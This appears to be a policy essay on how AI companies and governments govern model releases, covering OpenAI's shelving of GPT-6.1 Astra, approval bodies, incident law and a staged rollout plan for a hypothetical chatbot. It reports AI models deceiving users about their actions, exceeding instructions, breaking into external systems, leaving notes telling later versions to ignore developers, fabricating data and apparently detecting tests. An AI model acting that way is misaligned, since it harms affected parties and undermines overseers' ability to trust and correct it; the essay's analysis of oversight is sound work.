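The strongest example of restraint is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a product it had nearly finished. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press called this a delay, and other outlets called it a cancellation. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users what it had or had not done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). It also went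 beyond its instructions without asking first.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance keeping a model within the limits of its task against making it lazy when it met obstacles. The new version was more persistent, which customers would have liked in many cases. OpenAI therefore rejected a marketable improvement because of how the model behaved. A year earlier, outsiders had little evidence that it would do this.

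OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that month. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites without permission, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Companies also compete for researchers, and that competition can favour caution.

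Waiting also cost OpenAI unusually little money, because a slightly better model would have brought in little extra revenue until the company had more computers to run it on. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save computing capacity. Withholding a model while a rival was taking its customers would be more impressive.

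Altman seems to think that restraint is hard for a company to sustain alone. Siddiqui reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked for collective action by developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". The request is partly self-interested, because a market leader could gain from rules that slow everyone down, but in making it OpenAI also admits that present incentives favour speed.

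### Does pressure cause companies to skip stages?

The cases above can't show how often this happens, because reporters investigate launches that fail, and a race with a rival makes a better story. Suppose there were 200 launches, half of them under pressure, and companies skipped a stage equally often in both groups. Reporters uncover half of the skipped stages in the races and a tenth of the others:

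| | Launches | Skipped a stage | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Not under pressure | 100 | 20 | 2 |

Anyone who counted the known cases would conclude that pressure made skipping five times as likely, when in this example it has no effect.

A hurried launch can escape this kind of scrutiny, as ChatGPT's did. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. OpenAI then released it to everyone at once. If it had failed as Tay did, people would now cite the launch as a standard example of recklessness.

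Comparing a company with its own earlier behavior avoids some of this bias. After a rival appeared, Google released a chatbot much sooner than had seemed likely. OpenAI's testing periods also shrank between GPT-4 and o3 as competition grew, although its tests became more automated too. These comparisons make it likely that competition leads to earlier launches and less time for testing. There is weaker evidence that it makes companies skip a stage entirely. The only confirmed example is the unapproved testing in India, which probably began before the race with ChatGPT.

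Competition is even harder to blame for the harm that followed. Microsoft missed a complaint about Bing's behaviour that it had received months before the launch. In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test of its sycophantic update but relied on the wrong measure. More time might have helped in both cases, but only if the companies had used it to look for the fault.

Companies could settle much of this question by publishing how many days they planned for each stage of every release and how many they spent. They would have to include the quiet launches, which are missing from the public record and are needed for comparison. If companies cut stages short mainly in the weeks after a rival's announcement, competition would be hard to rule out as the cause.

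## Who can stop a release or order a withdrawal?

At the leading AI companies, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appointed usually makes the final decision on a release. Someone who wants to delay a release when a rival has just launched has to persuade that person. Governments have recently gained some power to overrule these decision-makers, but mostly only after a model is on sale.

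### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the review of potentially dangerous models to a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding it.

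OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a further power for the board's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release.

A board's formal power may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors responsible lost their seats. The dispute was not about a particular release, but directors considering whether to block one will probably take it into account.

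Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) leaves the decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body", an internal council.

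These rules cover only severe dangers, and OpenAI's group reviews a minor update only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable. The group would probably never have reviewed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Decisions about a chatbot's personality are ordinary product decisions, and companies publish much less about who makes them.

### Do the frameworks promise staged release or rollback?

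None of the three companies' frameworks commits the company to widening access in steps, or specifies a measurement that would require it to return users to an earlier version. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These conditions typically apply when a model has a dangerous ability and the safeguards aren't ready. They offer little guidance on a fault that appears when 5% of users have the model.

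OpenAI's framework lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as one possible safeguard against misuse, but the list is only illustrative. The framework requires rollback procedures for changes to critical infrastructure around highly capable models, but doesn't specify what should trigger them. If safeguards seem to be failing after release, OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, which is weaker than promising to withdraw the model. The 2025 version also gave less priority to safety drills, although a quick rollback depends on rehearsal.

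Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to having a rollback trigger. Under it, Anthropic would replace a released model with a less capable one if the model turned out to have crossed a dangerous threshold and interim protections were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned many of its firm commitments into public goals.

Google's framework requires approval of a written safety case before "general availability", which leaves a loophole because a preview can be released first. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later.

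The law may discourage companies from promising more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the state could sue a company that set a precise trigger and then ignored it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet this requirement. It describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond the law, so OpenAI's stricter promises may be harder to enforce than its vaguer ones. In any case, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter a company of OpenAI's size.

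According to the same document, OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models that it prepares for European regulators. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI released or planned new models in September, October and November 2026, so this exception could apply much of the time.

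### The Deployment Safety Board

The clearest test of an internal approval process involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body. Microsoft confirmed that the board approved the 2022 tests of GPT-4 in India only afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who made this public, also told the *New York Times* of hearing that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. This part of the account is second-hand, and Microsoft did not confirm it.

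OpenAI's directors seem to have known even less. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that one of them heard about the missing approval from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, it turned out the safety board had approved only one.

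The safety board had formal authority, but evidently nothing in Microsoft's systems stopped its engineers from starting a test without approval. A company could fix this by setting its servers to run only versions with a signed approval, much as OpenAI's Control Room blocks requests from a research job that has lost permission. The rule would have to cover small tests too, which is how Microsoft described the Indian tests, because people tend to skip a check when they think a test is too minor to need one.

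We can't judge from one known failure how often the safety board's review worked. The companies have not published a list of what the board approved, delayed or refused, so we wouldn't know about a launch it quietly prevented. Approval after release is still a bad sign, because by then the board can only decide whether to withdraw something people are already using.

### What the law requires in December 2026

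The three laws that matter most are the European Union's AI Act and two American laws. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses one. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains how to comply. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

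| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incidents to report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Similar to California's |
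| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
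| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The deadlines in the European column come from the Code. Article 55 of the Act only requires companies to report "without undue delay", although Fortune (2026) attributed the two-day and 15-day limits to that article. A company that hasn't signed the Code can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, the company might have to report the death in Europe within ten days, but SB 53 usually wouldn't cover it.

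The Code is also the only one of these texts that deals directly with staged release. It gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, in which a model goes first to vetted users and access widens as monitoring produces evidence, but does not require it. Signatories do have to monitor their models after release and, if the risk becomes unacceptable, restrict or withdraw them where necessary.

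Since August the European Commission has been able to test a model itself, demand safeguards, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and can accept binding promises instead of issuing an order. This process suits a lasting danger better than a fault that reaches all users in two days.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. The amended act requires developers to publish plans and report incidents.

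### When governments have forced a suspension

Governments could act before they had laws specific to AI. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator cited a recent bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

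ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, a form for users to refuse the use of their data in training, and a question about age. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court. The order shows that one national regulator can take a chatbot offline almost at once and get changes within a month. The order did not make the model's answers any safer, because the regulator's powers concerned data.

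In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without consent. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised or introduced safeguards. Here too, the governments used general powers over online services.

The fastest and broadest intervention came from the United States, which had no law requiring approval before release. In June 2026, the federal government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with a new classifier. The government showed that it could stop a leading model within days, but companies can't plan for such an intervention as they can for a published rule, and the same government could choose not to intervene next time.

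Suspensions affect every user in the country, including those whose use was harmless. A regulator with better tools could order something narrower, such as switching off image generation, returning users to the previous version, or holding a rollout at its present stage. To do that, it would need to know which versions exist and who has them.

### What OpenAI discloses voluntarily

In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the incident didn't fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

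According to Fortune, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly. American law would not have helped them much either, because California keeps incident reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

Nine days later OpenAI announced its own rules for telling the public about misbehaving models. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

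- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer, and no fixed target applies.

OpenAI employees who think a case should be made public can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

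OpenAI published six cases at the same time. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries that instructed its later self to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked passwords for online services, failed to get the data it needed, and invented a company's earnings.

These reports are useful because most of the behaviour would have been too minor, or too hard to classify, for any of the three laws. But the targets are weakest where outsiders have most at stake, because cases involving other organisations, as the wiki and Hugging Face incidents did, would generally go on the track with no deadline. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, yet Fried and Sabin date some of it to October and January. OpenAI may have discovered the older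 cases late. If so, even with a promise to publish within six days, how soon the public learns of a case depends on how quickly monitoring finds it.

### Should a company make this decision?

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but argues that the company should not have been the one to decide. A company has a strong financial interest in selling the best model, and some users were already promising to move to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept choosing well, its rivals might not. Jackson also doubts OpenAI in particular, because it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess a model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

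The people who built a model know most about it, and a government would struggle to hire enough of them. Another difficulty, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage the risks of these systems. A regulator would therefore have to grant or refuse permission without an agreed standard.

But companies misjudge their models too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Government testers can also find things that a company's own tests miss. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. But Jackson cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute in which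 the same model carried out unauthorised attacks in other simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The result is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. The report came out 25 days after Astra's release, and the institute had no power to act on it.

If a regulator had taken 30 days to review each of GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year, users would have waited up to 150 days in total for improvements, some of which fixed faults. This delay is a good reason not to require permission for every update, but a much weaker objection to reviewing a few new models a year, especially those that the developer itself considers dangerous. A company should never need permission to roll a model back.

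A regulator would also make mistakes. People blame regulators for harm from a product they approved but rarely notice the benefits lost when they delay one, so a regulator may be too cautious, just as a company may be too hasty. Excessive caution does little harm if it delays a model that would attack other people's computers, but a great deal if the model would mostly have helped people with their work.

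The company has the telemetry, past conversations and unreleased versions, while a regulator sees only what the company sends or what the regulator can demand. This limits what regulators can do now, but laws can change it. The Commission can already require access to a model for testing. A regulator could also ask for the comparison between a canary and its control group, which contains no private conversations. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions that test models before release, though testing alone would not give them the power to block one.

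It therefore seems reasonable to let companies decide on ordinary updates and to give a public body the power to hold back the most dangerous models. The body would need a deadline so that it could not block a release by failing to answer, and its decisions should be open to appeal.

Drug regulators have much more power than the European Commission has over AI models. No company can sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, while an AI company can release a model in Europe without permission, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. Even so, the FDA did not act quickly on Vioxx, which Merck itself withdrew almost four years after the first strong evidence of harm.

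## What would a complete rollout plan look like?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Larch, which has 100 million weekly users. Its next update makes Larch warmer and lets it draw on everything a user has ever told it, instead of a short list of saved facts. Both changes carry known risks. A warmer chatbot may flatter people, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

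The company could release the update in eight stages. The figures in the next two tables are starting points for a service of this size.

| Stage | Length | Entry condition | Conversation limit | Rollback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1 million past conversations | 3 days | Engineers have frozen the version and written down the triggers | One reply each, plus 10,000 simulated chats of 50 turns | No users to return |
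| 2,000 staff | 7 days | Replay set off no trigger, and a rollback rehearsal worked | None | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 volunteers | 6 weeks, but the next stage may start after 2 | Someone has answered every tester's doubts in writing | None | 15 minutes |
| 0.1% of users | 7 days | Two weeks with volunteers set off no trigger | 50 turns | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 21 days | Graders have enough replies to judge every trigger | 50 turns, but none for a random tenth | 15 minutes |
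| 10% | 7 days | Volunteers have finished six weeks | None | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 7 days | The old version's servers can take everyone back | None | 2 hours |
| 100% | 4 weeks of close monitoring | The first random users have had six weeks | None | 4 hours, using spare servers |

The volunteers start on day 10 and finish on day 52, when the 10% stage begins. Full release comes on day 66. By then the first 100,000 randomly chosen users have also had the update for six weeks. The average gap between GPT-4o's major updates was about 73 days, so a plan this long would have only just fit.

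Ordinary software rollouts move much faster. *Preproduction Deploys* (2021) describes a canary that receives 1% or 10% of traffic for some minutes, after which engineers keep the old version for some hours. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) describes a platform where changes must spend at least six days in a test environment. Those periods are long enough to catch faults that appear in server metrics, but a user may take weeks to become dependent on Larch.

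The 50-turn cap protects randomly chosen users, who did not volunteer, until the company knows how often long conversations go wrong. The uncapped tenth of the 1% cohort is 100,000 people. If each has ten conversations a week and 1% of those pass 50 turns, the company will see 30,000 long conversations in three weeks. If none of them goes wrong, the failure rate in long conversations is probably below 1 in 10,000.

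### Who stops the rollout, and when

| Stage | Signals added | Halt trigger | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Agreement with mistaken claims, banned content, invented memories | A known fault rises by half, beyond chance, or a serious new one appears | Head of evaluation |
| Staff | Testers' notes, including on two-hour personal conversations | Two testers independently say that Larch feels wrong | Head of safety testing |
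| Volunteers | Fortnightly questions on mood, sleep and time with friends | Larch's replies contribute to one serious harm, or wellbeing falls below the control group's | Clinical psychologist |
| 0.1% | Live grading of agreement, memories in the wrong account | Agreement is 5 points above the control group's, or one memory reaches the wrong person | Release manager on duty |
| 1% | Replies to distressed users, long conversations | Bad replies to distressed users are 3 points above the control group's | Release manager on duty |
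| 10% | Results by language, age group and subject | Any earlier trigger, within one of these groups | Release manager on duty |
| 50% | Server load, complaints | The old version could no longer take everyone back within two hours | Head of operations |
| 100% | Delayed reports from users, families and doctors | Any earlier trigger, measured against the old version's replies | Release manager on duty |

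The signals and triggers from earlier stages still apply. Anyone listed in the table can stop the rollout alone, but widening it also requires a signature from a reviewer outside the product team. The default response to a trigger is to stop widening the rollout immediately. If a user's saved memory reaches the wrong account, software automatically returns the whole cohort to the old version.

The trigger for stopping a rollout to volunteers is looser than the one in early drug trials, because some volunteers would show signs of suicidal planning in any week, whichever version they used. Counting every such case would stop every rollout, so a case counts only if a reviewer finds a link in the conversation itself.

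No control group remains after full release. The company can partly replace it by replaying a daily sample of new conversations through the old version and comparing the replies.

These thresholds need testing too. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats rollback margins as something to vary in experiments rather than as "fixed operational folklore". Larch's engineers could train a deliberately flattering version and put it through the replay stage; if no trigger fires, the thresholds are too loose.

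### Replaying and restoring memory

Old conversations contain no memories written by the new system, so simply replaying them would leave half the update untested. Nubank, a digital bank, has the same gap in its customer service simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that the bank replaces any tool that changes stored data with artificial responses, so the simulations don't test lasting changes.

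Larch's engineers could feed consenting users' past conversations to the new memory system in order before generating the next reply. Recreating the environment in which a conversation took place can make a replay much more realistic. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions with a model imitating the tools, and had another model try to pick out the real session. It mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to live services.

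Memory also complicates the rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends restoring a saved copy of the old memory or changing the format in a way that engineers can reverse. Larch could keep updating the old list of facts alongside the new memories until the four weeks of close monitoring end. After a rollback, the old version would use the old list, and the new memories would stay locked until someone had checked them.

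### What each stage can rule out

In the table below, the third column is calculated with the rule of three. The last column shows the smallest increase the company could reliably detect in a behavior that 0.15% of users already show in a given week, assuming a control group of equal size and a single planned check.

| Stage | People with the update | If nobody is harmed, the rate is below | People that could still mean at full release | Smallest detectable increase |
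|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 150,000 | No control group |
| Volunteers | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 | 130% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 | 35% |
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 300 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 | 3% |
| 50% | 50 million | 1 in 17 million | 6 | 1.5% |

If a million replayed replies showed no instance of a fault, its rate would be below about 1 in 330,000 replies, but this applies only to faults that a single reply can reveal. All these limits cover only harms that the company recognises and that appear during the stage. For a harm that takes six weeks to appear, the volunteers provide the only evidence before the 10% stage, and the limit is 1 in 3,300. The first random cohort lowers it to 1 in 33,000 just before full release. Staff and volunteers also differ from other users, so limits based on them may not hold for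 everyone.

A cohort large enough to have a 95% chance of revealing a harm will include, on average, three people who suffer it. That may be acceptable if the harm is a bad mood or a wrong answer, but not if it is a death.

The percentages would be wrong for a service of another size. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so 0.1% would be 1.2 million people. An operator should choose the number of people it needs, then calculate the percentage.

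### Where the parts come from

A complete rollout plan takes five elements from software practice: random shares of traffic, a control group that runs at the same time, a frozen version, a rehearsed rollback and an automatic response to unmistakable faults.

The plan borrows its six-week follow-up, wellbeing questions, outside reviewer and doctors' reports from drug safety, along with the rule that shortening a stage requires a written amendment.

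Chatbots need some parts that neither field offers ready-made: replay of past conversations, a cap on turns with an uncapped comparison group, locked memories, and a trigger based on how testers feel about a personality. These parts have the shortest track record, so they are the most likely to need changing.

### What published templates leave vague

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is the most official template, and it applies to government agencies. It requires agencies to use a phased rollout, for example by splitting traffic between versions. It recommends, but does not require, that they define a rollback strategy, return automatically to the last stable version after predefined critical failures, and have a person decide what to do about other failures. It also says agencies should set alert thresholds and decide whom to alert.

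The standard gives no cohort sizes, stage lengths or numerical triggers, and doesn't say who may stop a rollout. An agency could therefore move from 1% to 100% of users in an afternoon and still count as having phased its rollout. Leaving out the numbers is reasonable, because one set is unlikely to suit both a tax chatbot and a system that sorts photographs, but the standard could require each agency to write down its own before it starts.

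*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) reports that Nubank starts new versions of its customer service agents at 1–5% of traffic. The bank monitors customer satisfaction, errors, and how often people need a human, but the paper gives no thresholds for stopping a rollout. Satisfaction is a fairly good signal when a customer wants to know where a bank card is, but it would be a poor one for Larch because people often like flattery.

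Academic schemes are more precise about some parts:

- Wu and Xu have four stages, but give the canary's share and length as symbols for the operator to fill in.
- Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, suggest a limit of 0.1% on catastrophic outcomes in high-risk tests, which would take about 3,000 clean tests to confirm. For the live canary, they ask only for a "low anomaly rate".
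- *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) rolls a version back if it passes fewer than 60% of its checks, and holds it for human review if it passes more but not all. This counts every check equally, so failing one privacy check leads to a milder response than failing half the checks on style.
- *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) asks for a stated response time as well as a rollback action, which most of the others omit.

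*Evidence-Governed Adoption* has the most thorough statistical requirements. It requires operators to set the canary's criteria in advance and use tests that remain valid when results are checked repeatedly. It also addresses the possibility that the model grading the replies may favour the new version, which the other schemes mostly pass over.

The paper simulates this problem. A harmful update lowers true quality by 0.10, but the grader overrates it by 0.25, so it appears to improve quality by 0.15 and passes a threshold of 0.05. Without a correction, at least one harmful update got through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. When the simulation measured the grader's error on a separate sample and subtracted it, no harmful updates got through. But when that sample understated the error, harmful updates got through in all 3,000 series. Larch's experts should therefore check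 the grader on replies from the new version, drawn from the same traffic as the rollout, because a set of old examples could understate the grader's error.

### Would the plan have worked in four past cases?

Larch's triggers draw on lessons from these very failures, so this is a generous test.

Microsoft would probably have found Bing Chat's February 2023 hostility at the staff stage, because the plan requires testers to hold two-hour personal conversations. Roose's conversation turned strange by the 16th reply. If staff had missed it, 10,000 volunteers with no turn limit would very likely have found it within days. Microsoft's limited preview was a stage of this kind, but it had no published trigger.

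Replay would have exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update on the first day if OpenAI had measured how often the model agreed with mistaken claims. Without that measure, the testers' doubts would have held the release at the staff stage, but investigators might have looked only at tone. The random stages could well have then missed the sycophancy, as OpenAI's own A/B test did.

**The GPT-5 launch, August 2025.** The plan would have only partly worked here. Volunteers and the 0.1% cohort would probably have reported the factual mistakes and disrupted work. Volunteers would have said little about the loss of GPT-4o, but randomly selected users who lost it would have complained, and OpenAI would still have had to decide whether their distress counted as a fault. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported similar complaints in November, when users called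 the loss of another popular model "painful". A company can reduce the shock by launching the new model first and retiring the old one months later.

Replaying recent posts from X would probably have revealed Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 within hours. But xAI said the old instructions had returned by accident, so they would not have been sent to the replay stage. The plan would have helped only if Grok's servers had rejected any system prompt without a signed approval. A small cohort would also have given less protection than usual, because Grok posts in public and millions of people can read a reply written for one user in a thousand. If Musk was right that part of the problem lay in the underlying model, the control group would have had that problem too, so only an absolute limit on hateful posts could have stopped the release.

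### Changing the plan for an urgent security fix

Suppose a flaw in Larch lets strangers read users' memories and exposes 50 people an hour. Waiting 66 days for the repair would expose about 79,000 people. The company should first switch memory off with a feature flag, after which the repair may no longer be urgent.

If no switch exists, the stages can shrink to an hour of replay, then half an hour each with staff, 1% of users and 10% of users. The repair would reach everyone after two and a half hours, and the delay would lead to 125 more exposures. These stages are long enough to find a crash like CrowdStrike's, but far too short to find a change in personality. The release should therefore contain only the fix, or teams will learn to label ordinary updates as urgent.

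If the repair fails, rolling back won't help, because the old version still has the flaw. The company should instead switch off the affected function or, if it can't, take Larch offline. It also can't keep a control group on the unsafe version, so it should use replay to do the skipped checks over the following week.

### Changing the plan for a dangerous capability

If Larch could plan a serious cyberattack, the company could not accept an average of three cases in order to gather evidence. It should instead start with users it trusts, and widen access only when the safeguards improve.

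*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends assigning a change to a risk tier before anyone evaluates it, so that a company isn't tempted to lower the tier after a good result. In the highest tier, specialists would review a model before staff could use it, and paid attackers would replace the volunteers. Vetted organisations would come next, and a government may also have a say in which ones, as the US government did with GPT-5.6.

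Once the safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them, the company can begin the ordinary plan with volunteers, using the public version with every safeguard switched on. The personality and memory still need six weeks of testing. One trigger has to be stricter than before. If the company confirms even one way around the safeguards that gives real help with an attack, it should suspend the dangerous function for everyone outside the vetted group, even if no one has used the bypass to cause harm.
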